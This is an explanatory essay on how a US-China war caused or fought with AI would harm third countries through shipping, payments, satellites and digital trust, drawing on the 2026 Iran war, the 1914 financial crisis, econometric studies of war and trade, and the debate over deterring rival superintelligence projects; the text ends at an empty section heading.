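# How an AI-driven war between major powers would spread through supply chains, currencies, satellites and digital trust

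## What the claim is, and how a war reaches countries outside it

A major power is a state whose economy and armed forces matter worldwide. Analysts who model a war between two such states most often choose the United States and China. The states that fight are the belligerents, and every other state is a third country, whatever its sympathies or legal status. Spillover is the harm that the war does to third countries, such as fuel that costs too much, a factory without parts, a payment that never arrives, or a sailor killed on a merchant ship.

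The claim is that a war between major powers, caused by artificial intelligence (AI) or fought with it, would seriously harm third countries. This combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a war between major powers would badly hurt third countries with or without AI. The second is that AI would make that harm larger, faster or different in kind. A reader can accept the first and doubt the second. A large estimate of lost trade supports only the first, unless it includes a separate estimate of AI's effect, though it is easily mistaken for support for both.

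Let *p* be the probability that the war happens in a given period, and *H* the harm to third countries if it does. Expected harm is then *p* × *H*, and AI could raise either term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI race raises *p* from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. Expected harm rises by half, even though the war would be no worse for anybody if it happened. Nearly all the evidence on shipping, payments and chips is about *H*, so it has no bearing on an increase that comes from *p*.

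### Three roles for AI

AI is a cause when it makes the war more likely. For example, a government might bomb a rival's laboratories because it fears the rival is months away from a decisive lead in AI. In this role, AI affects *p*.

AI is a means when it changes how the warring powers fight. A military hacking unit might use an AI model to find an unknown flaw in banking software and shut down an enemy's payments. The same attack could shut down payments in every country outside the war whose banks use that software.

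AI is an exposed asset when the world economy depends on it and could lose it. For example, a hospital in a third country could lose its scheduling system if a missile destroyed the data centre hosting the AI service it runs on. The missile need not contain any AI, so this exposure grows with ordinary commercial use, even if no army adopts the technology. In the autumn of 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American-owned data centres in the Middle East, according to *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a newsletter's roundup of press reports.

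Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued for the AI half of the claim in an April 2026 column. The column was about Mythos, an AI model whose American developer, Anthropic, was then restricting who could use it. Kempe cites reports that Mythos can find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the systems behind finance, communications and critical infrastructure. He writes that central bankers and financial leaders raised Mythos with the Council in private as often as they raised slow growth, energy prices or debt. He calls wars like the one around Iran familiar by comparison, because governments can analyse how they work and limit their escalation using established methods.

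This is an opinion column, and claims of having been right that rest on private conversations are hard to weigh. The argument also overlooks that familiar kinds of harm can still be very large. The ceasefire in force when Kempe wrote broke down in July, which casts doubt on his confidence in the playbook. The mechanism still holds. If many countries run the same software, one flaw exposes all of them, and a tool that finds flaws with little effort makes it easier to hurt many bystanders at once.

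### How a channel fails

A war spills over into other countries through channels, which are systems such as shipping or payments that those countries share with the belligerents. A channel can fail in three ways. The first is direct damage, such as a missile hitting a ship. The second is restriction, which is a government decision, such as using a navy to close a shipping lane. The third is withdrawal, in which private firms stop serving the channel to protect themselves, although nobody has attacked them and no government has forbidden them to operate. For example, an insurer cancels its cover and the shipowner keeps the fleet in port.

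All of this happened in 2026 in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) cites an advisory from the Joint Maritime Information Center, which warns merchant crews of threats. According to the advisory, unidentified projectiles struck three outbound tankers on 22 November. Five days earlier, an attack on a vessel of Adnoc Logistics & Services, an Emirati company, had killed a Jordanian sailor and injured eleven crew members. Both belligerents restricted shipping. Iran limited passage through the strait, while the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports and let neutral ships through, subject to questioning and inspection.

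Withdrawal was clearest in mid-June, just after Washington and Tehran agreed on a framework to reopen the strait. The oil price fell by about 5 per cent the next Monday, but shipping companies were slower to respond. *Shippers remain cautious on Hormuz strait transit* (Okasaka, Lerh and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies in Asia and Europe said confidence could take weeks to rebuild and that they were waiting for details, including on mine clearance.

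Different people have to fix each kind of failure. Engineers repair direct damage as fast as parts and money allow. A government can lift a restriction by signing an order. Withdrawal ends only when many separate firms each decide that the fee is worth the risk, and a ceasefire does not oblige any of them to return. A few attacks can also scare off many ships, so the number of ships hit is a poor measure of the harm.

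The terms damage, restriction and withdrawal also apply to satellite navigation, payments and digital trust. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the Chinese BeiDou, supply position and exact time by radio. An attacker can damage this channel by jamming, which drowns out the signal, or by spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. In payments, a government imposes a restriction when it freezes a bank's accounts, and a foreign bank withdraws when it drops customers in the region for fear of sanctions. Digital trust is justified confidence that a message, image, person, record or program is who or what it appears to be. Enough forgeries will lead people to ignore genuine messages, which is also a withdrawal, though by millions of users instead of a few insurers.

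### Chokepoints and buffers

A chokepoint is a place, firm or system that many users depend on and cannot quickly replace. The standard example is the Strait of Hormuz. Gulf producers such as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia rely on it to reach world oil markets, and roughly a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through it (Ferragamo, 2026, *The Strait of Hormuz*). A factory that makes most of the world's supply of one component is also a chokepoint.

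The word "quickly" is important to the definition because most things can be replaced eventually. Saudi Arabia can send some of its crude by pipeline to Yanbu on the Red Sea, so the strait is less of a chokepoint for Saudi oil than it looks on a map. But a substitute route can also fail. AVDD summarises an Associated Press account in which disruption on that pipeline and attacks in the strait together reduced the region's exports in November.

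A buffer is a stock, spare capacity or a fallback that delays or absorbs a shock. If a country holds a stock of *S* units and the war cuts its supply by *d* units a day, it can keep consuming at its usual rate for *S*/*d* days. A stock equal to 90 days of imports will therefore last 270 days if the war stops a third of those imports. After that, the country has to consume less or outbid other buyers.

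Buffers therefore hide harm until they run out. Edward Fishman, a specialist in economic warfare, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* that the strait's months of closure rapidly ran down oil stocks around the world, and that by June analysts were warning of a sharp rise in prices unless traffic resumed. Anyone who judged the damage by prices alone in the early weeks would have missed the falling stocks. Some things, such as navigation signals and next week's card payments, can't be stored at all, so the buffer has to be a second system that already works when the first one fails.

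### What can count as evidence

No AI-enabled war between two major powers has occurred. What exists instead is economic models, the record of earlier wars, and partial cases.

Economists model a war's economic effects by taking data on who buys what from whom, removing the trade that the war would interrupt, and calculating how far output falls in each country. This can show which countries are most exposed and roughly how much they would lose from a given interruption, but not whether the interruption would take that form. The economists have to assume how long the war lasts, how easily buyers find substitutes, and whether frightened firms also abandon trade that no government has restricted. The estimates can change greatly with those assumptions.

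Historians can establish from earlier wars what navies seized, what insurers refused to cover and how neutral countries found food and coal, so none of this has to be assumed. The two world wars were also full-scale wars between major powers, which no recent conflict has been. But neutral countries in 1914 and 1939 did not depend on satellites, data centres or advanced chips, so the record is much better on shipping and money than on anything digital.

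A partial case is a recent event in which one channel failed or a major power fought a smaller state. These events involved today's insurers, banks and data centres, but they were smaller than a war between major powers. Their effects cannot simply be scaled up, because third countries get through a limited shock by turning to other suppliers, and a larger war might cut off those suppliers too. Spillover could therefore grow much faster than the size of the war.

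The ideal evidence for the part of the claim about AI would be the same war fought twice, once with AI and once without. Models could in principle simulate that comparison, but history and partial cases cannot provide it, so the part about AI rests on longer chains of inference than the part about war.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear exchange would do far more harm than any disruption to trade, money or satellites. The economists whose estimates bear on the claim assume that no belligerent uses nuclear weapons, so their figures cover only a conventional war. Treating those figures as an average over all possible wars would understate the expected harm.

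### The 2026 Iran war

The US-Israeli war against Iran is the most extensive partial case. *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (Goel, 2026) is the source for most of the dates up to early November. On 28 February American and Israeli forces opened the war with nearly 900 airstrikes and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel and on American bases in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and in March it attacked merchant ships in the strait. On 7 April President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire. Peace talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April and the United States then blockaded Iranian ports, but Trump extended the truce on 21 April.

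On 14 June he announced the framework deal, and signed it three days later. On paper, it extended the ceasefire by sixty days, reopened the strait and lifted the blockade. The deal held for about three weeks. On 7 July, after accusations that Iran had struck three ships, American forces hit dozens of targets in Iran, and the next day Trump declared the ceasefire "over", according to the timeline in the San Mateo Daily Journal. He reimposed the blockade on 13 July. The June memorandum expired in August and was not replaced.

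Direct fighting had slowed by October, but attacks on shipping had not. They affected 37 commercial vessels that month, the most in any month of the war, according to Reuters figures in Khaleej Times' *What Trump's decision to halt attacks but maintain Iran blockade means* (2026). On 9 November Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over" but kept the blockade in place. *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*, by Swan, Schmitt and Bergman, cites unnamed American officials who said that Iranian drones and missiles struck at least 15 commercial ships in the second half of November as they tried to leave under American protection, and that the fighting over the strait was the most intense since the summer. The Pentagon's chief spokesman called most of the information inaccurate, but the Joint Maritime Information Center had counted 17 tankers struck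 between 1 and 26 November, which makes the officials' account more credible.

On 1 December Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened to stop every other country's oil exports from the Gulf if the blockade continued, and Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement (IBTimes UK, *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*). On 3 December Iran announced that a tanker had caught fire after hitting a mine, a day after it reported four similar cases. There was no independent confirmation of the new report (National Herald, *Iran says oil tanker caught fire after hitting mine*).

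The war is a useful case because one belligerent is a major power, it involves current firms and systems, and direct damage, restriction and withdrawal all affected the same chokepoint over nine months. It also shows how "third countries" can be drawn into the fighting. Qatar and Kuwait came under fire because they host American bases. On 29 July, Saudi jets joined American ones in attacking Iran-backed militias in Iraq.

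It is an imperfect case mainly because Iran is not a major power. Swan and colleagues write that Iranian officials privately admit they cannot take out American warships. The US Navy could therefore escort tankers, and in November about two-thirds of the Gulf's oil exports left through the strait in protected convoys. China could threaten the escorts. Iran also plays a small part in world manufacturing and finance, so the war strained chip supply and dollar payments far less than a war with China would. The case is also relevant mostly to the part of the claim about war rather than AI, since a state can close a strait with drones, missiles, mines and radio warnings without any advanced AI.

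A war between the United States and China would therefore probably have larger effects than the Iran war through most channels. Oil may be the exception, because the Iran war took place at the oil market's most important chokepoint, the Strait of Hormuz, which a war in the western Pacific might leave open.

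## How earlier wars affected countries that were not fighting

Countries that stayed out of past wars still lost money, food and trade, and that record is the baseline for judging whether an AI-driven war would be worse for them. Historians have reconstructed single episodes in detail, especially the financial crisis of 1914, while economists have averaged the effects of hundreds of wars. Those average effects look fairly mild for most countries that weren't fighting, but the 1914 crisis was severe.

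### The financial crisis of 1914

In late July 1914 panic hit banks and stock markets in some 50 countries, according to the historian Richard Roberts in LBMA's *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*. The panic began when Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, before the fighting started.

The panic spread so far because merchants around the world paid each other through London. They used bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date. Bank Underground's *The Great War and the Bank of England as Market Maker of Last Resort* (2019) explains that these bills typically financed purchases of internationally traded goods on short-term credit. Suppose a Swedish mill bought American cotton for £1,000 and wanted three months to pay. The seller drew up a bill for that sum, and a London firm called an acceptance house guaranteed it for a fee. The guarantee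 made the bill safe enough that the seller could sell it at once to a discount house for slightly less than £1,000. Discount houses bought bills with money borrowed from the commercial banks. Three months later the mill sent pounds to the acceptance house, which paid whoever then held the bill.

The system needed a constant flow of new credit. Brown (1940), in *The International Gold Standard Reinterpreted, 1914-1934*, describes most foreign money in London as a revolving fund of working capital, already committed to freight, insurance, interest and bills about to fall due. After the ultimatum, London banks called in the money they had placed abroad, and frightened investors elsewhere pulled their money home through London, so many people suddenly needed pounds.

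On 27 July the acceptance houses stopped guaranteeing new bills, because they had to pay any guaranteed bill that the customer did not, and a war would stop German customers from paying. But new bills were the main source of the pounds that foreigners used to settle old ones. NatWest Group's *August 1914* reports that overseas borrowers who wanted to pay could not obtain sterling and so defaulted. The defaults weakened the acceptance houses further, and by 31 July eight of them were short of £50 million between them, more than three times the gold coin left at the Bank of England. 1914-1918-online's *War Finance Great Britain and Ireland* notes that debtors could not send gold instead, because war made it impossible to ship.

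Currency trading then largely stopped. From 30 July, London dealers had only nominal prices, at which hardly anyone could trade, for the currencies of Amsterdam, Zurich, Madrid and Stockholm. They also had only nominal prices for the currencies of India and Argentina from 31 July until 25 August.

People who could not borrow pounds sold shares and bonds to get them, and this selling forced stock exchanges to close even in countries that were not at war. By 30 July only London, New York and the official exchange in Paris were still open, so sellers everywhere turned to London, just as banks there were withdrawing the loans that brokers needed to buy. The London Stock Exchange closed soon after ten the next morning, four days before Britain entered the war. New York closed the same day, although the United States would stay neutral until 1917. Europeans had been selling American securities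 in huge amounts, and New York banks had to send the proceeds abroad. The banks had almost no sterling, so each sale threatened to drain their gold.

Up to this point, credit had failed mostly because lenders feared what a war would do and withdrew it, although no army had attacked a bank. Governments then added restrictions. Many declared moratoria, which let debtors postpone payment. Brown lists neutral Argentina, Brazil, Norway, Peru, Sweden and Switzerland among the countries that did so. Italy, also neutral, suspended payment on bills and limited withdrawals from bank deposits until March 1915. Each moratorium protected debtors at home but left creditors abroad without money they were counting on.

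This hurt the United States directly. Britain's moratorium stopped Americans from collecting some of what London owed them, while British creditors still demanded payment in gold. Ships had no insurance, so export grain piled up in the ports until the railways temporarily refused to carry more to the coast. The system that financed the cotton harvest broke down. American banks informally stopped exporting gold and issued emergency banknotes. In September they agreed to set up a $100 million gold fund to pay the country's foreign debts.

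The British state ended the crisis in London by taking over the risk. The Treasury kept the banks shut for four days, issued small banknotes to replace gold coins and suspended payment on many debts. The Bank of England then offered to buy almost any pre-war bill, with the Treasury covering its losses, and by early September it held nearly 40 per cent of the market. It also lent acceptance houses the money to pay off old bills. The support totalled about £200 million, or 9 per cent of GDP, according to the LBMA's account. No major bank failed, and exchange rates returned to their pre-war levels over the autumn, but the Stock Exchange stayed closed until January.

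The recovery from this worldwide failure was fast partly because the government that controlled the chokepoint wanted it open and had the means to reopen it. A country at war may prefer to keep a chokepoint closed.

### Economic warfare and neutral trade

Historians disagree about whether Britain had meant to do that. Nicholas Lambert, in *Planning Armageddon*, argues that the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had a secret plan to defeat Germany quickly by using Britain's near-monopolies in banking, communications and shipping. Under the plan, as summarised in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the government would bar British firms from any business that might help Germany, and the navy would catch any merchant ships that still tried to trade with it.

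A navy enforcing an ordinary blockade has to know who owns each cargo and where it will end up, and by 1914 trade had become too large and complicated for that. A crate addressed to a Dutch merchant might go on to Germany. Cutting off the credit and shipping that trade relied on would have avoided the need to trace each crate, but it also hit neutrals that had nothing to do with Germany.

In Lambert's account, Britain began carrying out the plan in August 1914 and gave it up within weeks. *Roundtable Review, Vol. XV, No. 18* (Epstein, Brobst and colleagues, 2014), a scholarly discussion of the book, describes the pressure on the government. British bankers and shippers wanted to keep profitable business with Germany, and neutral governments were furious. The United States was the angriest of the important neutrals. Southern farmers had borrowed to grow cotton and needed to sell it to repay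 the loans, but they could not find ships to carry it to Europe. President Woodrow Wilson's party relied on the South, and midterm elections were three months away. Wilson even tried to put German merchant ships sheltering in American ports under the American flag. Britain gave way and switched to a more traditional blockade, which Lambert considers largely ineffective.

Critics reply that Lambert's evidence and method are too flawed to support the claim that British leaders believed in 1912 that they had a plan for a quick, bloodless victory. Epstein, whose introduction is sympathetic to Lambert, points out that nine senior ministers attended the key meeting that year and that the government later gave the Admiralty advance authority to take some of the measures. These facts are good evidence that ministers took economic warfare seriously, but weaker evidence that they expected it to win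 the war by itself.

For neutrals, what stopped the cotton matters more than the argument about intentions. Lambert mainly blames a British restriction. Brown, writing in 1940, attributes the trouble at American ports to the danger from submarines, the lack of insurance and the collapse of credit, which are mostly forms of withdrawal rather than restriction. Both probably contributed, and no one has cleanly separated their effects. A neutral government could protest to London about a restriction, as Wilson did successfully, but protests could not make insurers less afraid. Most neutrals also had far less influence in London than the United States did.

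### How much trade is lost

Single episodes cannot show what war usually does to trade. Glick and Taylor (2010), in *Collateral Damage*, estimated it from records of trade between pairs of countries going back to 1870. They used a gravity model, which economists named after Newton's law because it has a similar form. Two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart:

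*T* = *k* × *Y*₁ × *Y*₂ / *D*

Here *T* is the trade between the two countries, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the sizes of their economies, *D* is the distance between them and *k* is a constant. Economists take logarithms, estimate how strongly each factor matters, and add others, such as a shared language, to predict how much two countries would normally trade. They measure the effect of war as the gap between that prediction and what the countries actually traded while one or both were fighting, and in the years afterwards. If a war lowered the logarithm of trade by 0.1, trade would be about 10 per cent below normal.

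Glick and Taylor find that wars greatly reduce trade and that the effects persist after the wars end. Trade falls most between enemies, but neutral countries' trade with the belligerents falls too. They also tried to account for reverse causation, since countries that already trade less may be more likely to fight.

The political scientists Katherine Barbieri and Jack Levy had reached a different conclusion in *Sleeping with the Enemy* (1999). They followed trade between a few pairs of states before, during and after wars, and found that enemies often kept trading and that war usually did little lasting damage to their trade. The two results are compatible because average trade can fall steeply while some pairs carry on. Glick and Taylor are the better source on how much trade a typical war destroys, since a few pairs are a poor guide to the average. Barbieri and Levy's findings are still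 a useful warning against assuming that trade between enemies drops to zero.

During the First World War, according to Brown, money continued to move between Germany's side and the Allies through Germany's neutral neighbours, especially Switzerland. A neutral country can earn money as a go-between, but it also becomes a place that the warring countries want to police.

### Output and prices

Lost trade does not measure how much poorer a country becomes, because the country may find other suppliers. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the whole effect. Its data cover the economies of 60 countries from 1870 to 2023 and include 694 cases of a war starting on some country's territory, about a third of them in wars between states.

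The study separates countries where the fighting takes place, which it calls war sites, from belligerents that fight only abroad and from third countries. To find the war sites of wars between states, the economists located 1,737 battles on the map. They measured a war's intensity by its casualties, meaning the dead, wounded, missing and captured of all armies, as a share of the war site's population. For each year after a war began, they then estimated how far a country's output and prices had moved from their earlier trend. For third countries the core of the calculation is:

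change in output = *b* × *E* × *S*

*S* is the intensity of the war, *E* is the third country's imports from the war site the year before, as a share of its GDP, and *b* is the number to estimate. The full version adds up all the wars that began that year and controls for shared borders and recent economic trends.

When casualties reach 2 per cent of the population, which is close to the average, output in the country where the war is fought falls by almost 10 per cent within about four years and takes around twelve years to recover fully. Prices rise to about 20 per cent above trend. Countries that fight only abroad lose no output on average, probably because military spending makes up for lost trade.

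A third country whose imports from the war site equal 3 per cent of its GDP loses about 2 per cent of output, and its prices rise noticeably. For comparison, Germany's imports from France were about 2 per cent of German GDP in 2023. A third country with no such trade and no shared border is largely unaffected. The economists explain this as a supply shock. Factories at the war site produce and export less, so foreign customers pay more and produce less themselves. In neighbouring countries, share prices also fall because investors fear the war will cross the border.

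Estimates of how war affects output could be misleading if bad economic times also cause wars. Federle and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only wars between states, leaving out six that governments appear to have started for short-term economic reasons. The results hardly changed, so it is reasonable to read them as effects of war. Output is still a crude measure of harm, because a country's GDP can rise in wartime while its people live worse.

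### Why distance has sometimes helped

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, reported that output in neighbouring countries fell by more than 10 per cent over five years, that losses shrank with distance, and that very distant countries could gain. The 2026 version no longer reports the gains found in earlier versions, only that countries without trade links or a shared border lose little or nothing.

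The estimated loss at the war site also shrank, from about 30 per cent in the June 2024 version to 20 per cent in the September version and almost 10 per cent in the final one, probably because the sample of wars changed. Schularick (2024), one of the economists, describes an early sample that covered only wars with more than 10,000 casualties, while the final sample also includes many smaller wars and civil wars. The smallest and most recent figure is therefore not necessarily the most relevant to a war between major powers.

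Countries far from a war may lose little because they bought little from the places where it is fought. They may gain because customers who have lost a supplier turn to them, and because belligerents need food and weapons. In August 1914 the United States could not sell its cotton or pay its debts, but by December European war orders had begun to dominate its trade and the dollar was rising against the belligerents' currencies. Such gains depend on ships getting through and buyers being able to pay.

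The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has found something similar for conflicts since 1945. In a chapter of its April outlook, Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) estimate that output falls by about 7 per cent over five years where the fighting happens. Neighbours and trading partners have modest losses that fade as they adjust. Most of these conflicts were small and took place within one country, so they are a weak guide to a war between two major powers.

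Distance also gives little protection when a war raises the price of something everybody buys. In its main scenario, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast that the war in the Middle East would help slow world growth to 3.1 per cent that year, with the worst effects in poorer countries, especially those that import commodities. Importers can pay more for oil even if they buy none from the Gulf. The forecast assumed a war limited in length and scope, and the IMF warned that a longer or broader one could weaken growth significantly.

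### Applying the averages to the United States and China

Suppose the two countries fought at sea and over Taiwan, with little fighting on the Chinese mainland. Federle and colleagues exclude naval battles and fighting on remote islands when they identify war sites, so the attack on Pearl Harbor does not make the United States one. By the same rules, Taiwan would be the war site and China only a belligerent. The formula would then measure a third country's exposure by what it buys from Taiwan and omit the loss of Chinese goods, which would matter far more for most countries.

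Even if China counts as a war site, measuring intensity by casualties could understate the economic damage. Casualties of 2 per cent of China's population would be about 28 million people. A war could stop most of China's trade with a tiny fraction of that number, and the formula would class it as minor. The economists got similar results when they replaced casualties with an index built from newspaper reports of geopolitical risk. That supports their findings for past wars, in which heavy fighting and heavy economic damage tended to go together, but a blockade could cause heavy economic damage with little fighting.

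Scaling up the loss by trade is also unreliable. Canada's imports from the United States equal about 15 per cent of its GDP, five times the exposure in the 3 per cent example, so multiplying the 2 per cent loss by five gives 10 per cent. Federle and colleagues found no sign in their data that losses grow faster than exposure, which gives the multiplication some support, but few countries have ever depended so heavily on a war site. The multiplication also assumes that Canada could replace American goods as easily as another country could replace goods from a much smaller supplier.

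Replacing suppliers would be harder for everyone. In 1914 the United States was the large, distant, neutral economy that could sell to the belligerents, but this time it would be one of them. Dropping the two world wars from the data barely changes the results, so the averages mostly describe wars in which the biggest economies kept trading with the rest of the world.

Annual averages can miss a sudden crisis too. The worst of the 1914 panic lasted a few weeks, and a government spent heavily to repair much of the damage to world payments by the end of the year. That year's GDP would show little of this, and would not show what would have happened without the rescue. The 60 countries also leave out most of the world's states, because those states produce only about a tenth of world output. A food or fuel shortage could be a disaster in several of them and barely change the average.

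## What artificial intelligence changes about such a war

Governments fought nearly all the wars in that record without AI. AI could make another major war more likely, speed up the fighting once it began, and turn more civilian systems into targets.

### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

The argument for attacking first concerns superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that supporters of an American race to superintelligence already make. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care most about survival.

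An advantage in artificial intelligence would be decisive only if its owner could stop an enemy from retaliating with nuclear weapons. It would also have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A government that believed a rival's project could meet both conditions would see it as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the project succeeded. It might gamble that a limited attack, using hackers or conventional missiles, would lead only to a limited war.

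In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on the same idea. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, sets out the theory's reasoning with China as the state that is behind. In this account, whoever gets superintelligence first can dominate everyone else. China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather slow down than fight China. China therefore threatens to wreck any American project that goes too far, and the United States holds back. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, by Delaney, describes the predicted attacks as cyberattacks on data centres and possibly strikes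 on the computing and energy facilities that training depends on.

The trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

A simple inequality helps to locate the disagreements. Let *q* be the probability that the rival's project leads to domination, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the probability that an attack stops the project, and *C* the expected cost of the war that the attack might start. A government that weighed only these things would attack if

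*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 100, that an attack works half the time, and that it carries a 20 per cent risk of a nuclear war that would also mean a loss of 100, so *C* is 20. If the government thinks *q* is 10 per cent, the left side is 5 and attacking makes no sense. If only its belief about the rival's laboratory changes, and it becomes convinced that *q* is 80 per cent, the left side is 40 and it attacks.

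Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the numbers would ever justify an attack. Progress may stay gradual, and China was only about six months behind when they wrote in April 2025. China might also steal the finished model instead of attacking. An attack might achieve little, because the developer could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or put its computers underground. It could also provoke nuclear retaliation, since the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, *q* is small however good the AI becomes.

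Other critics doubt that the threat would work as a deterrent. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, so the attacker has to decide how much progress is too much. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.) Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

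Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these objections treat MAIM as if it were nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has a superweapon, so the attacker does not need to survive a first strike, and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out. They expect a recursion to take months or years, and they think the data centres it needs are too large and too hot to hide. They also deny that a deterrent needs an exact red line, citing the American threat of nuclear retaliation for a severe cyberattack, which has never had a precise threshold but which no rival seems eager to test.

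That example also supports Wildeford and Delaney. If a vague nuclear threat deters cyberattacks on American power grids, it might also deter them on American data centres, and then the sabotage that MAIM predicts would not happen. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that a government facing domination would take a risk that a government with an ordinary grievance would not. The dispute then depends on *q*, which nobody knows how to measure.

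They also compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which were under way when they wrote in September 2025. Five months later, the United States and Israel started a full-scale war against Iran. The case is weak evidence of whether China would dare to strike the United States, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But it shows that limited action against a feared technology may escalate and can harm third countries.

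The two camps agree more about the danger than about the remedy. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, and they blame the race to superintelligence. Their remedy is to keep each side's AI projects visible and easy to sabotage while governments negotiate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, so that an attack on it would achieve less. That would lower *s*, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that if a country heavily protects its data centres, rivals could take this as a sign that it is preparing to dominate them.

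*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as high if countries threaten each other with sabotage or if the American government races for superintelligence, medium if governments leave AI mostly to companies, and low under an international halt. These ratings are the judgements of two MIRI researchers who favour a halt, and the paper reports no calculation behind them.

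*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, also at RAND, sets out the variables that push states towards preventive war in general and asks how they would apply to AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this work in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* when they say it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a recursion were plainly under way.

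On present evidence, a deliberate attack on a rival's AI programme looks unlikely, but it would become more likely if AI began to improve very fast and governments noticed.

### A crisis over Taiwan

War could also become more likely even if nobody plans to destroy a laboratory. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions, making a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. A dispute might begin with a collision at sea or an election, but each government would also consider who would control the chips afterwards, which would make it harder to back down.

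They state this briefly and do not test it. The chips could also make war less likely, since a government that depends on Taiwanese factories has a strong reason not to start a war around them. That restraint would weaken if China learned to do without the factories, or decided that denying them to the United States was worth losing them itself.

Rendall and colleagues describe how AI could mislead both sides about their chances of winning. A government can count an enemy's missiles by satellite but cannot measure how good its AI systems are that way, and even the people who build AI often misjudge this. Two governments can therefore look at the same balance of forces and each conclude that it would win. Secret hacking makes this worse, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that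 AI might instead reduce miscalculation by improving information and helping to monitor arms agreements. Any judgment about which effect would be larger is a guess.

### From sensor to strike

Suppose a navy wants to destroy a missile launcher mounted on a truck. A satellite takes thousands of pictures, and an analyst has to notice the truck in one of them. Other analysts check intercepted radio signals to confirm what it is and work out where it is heading. Planners choose a weapon that can reach it in time, and lawyers and intelligence officers check what else is nearby. A commander approves the strike, a crew fires the weapon, and an analyst checks new pictures to see whether it hit.

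AI mostly shortens the early steps. Image-recognition software can search all the pictures at once, and other programs can combine them with radio signals and drone footage and suggest a weapon. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares this to a car insurer whose phone app uses driving patterns to identify whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Until recently, he writes, militaries could not reliably track targets that survive by moving or hiding, such as aircraft carriers, submarines and many missiles. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) list hiding versus finding as one of four military competitions that AI could reshape.

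AI can speed up finding a target and planning a strike, but the missile flies no faster and a commander still needs time to think. If finding and planning take five hours, and approval and flight take 30 minutes each, the whole process takes six hours. If AI cuts finding and planning to five minutes, the total falls to 65 minutes, and approval goes from a twelfth of the total to almost half. Anyone who wants to go faster will next look to shorten approval, and the commander knows that the target may leave while he hesitates.

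This matters most for nuclear weapons. Mobile launchers and submarines let a country retaliate after a surprise attack. If its leaders believe an enemy can find every launcher and submarine, they have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state falling behind might also let software make part of the launch decision, as the Soviet Union partly did with its Dead Hand system. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but it is less clear that every nuclear power would.

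### Less time for countries outside the war

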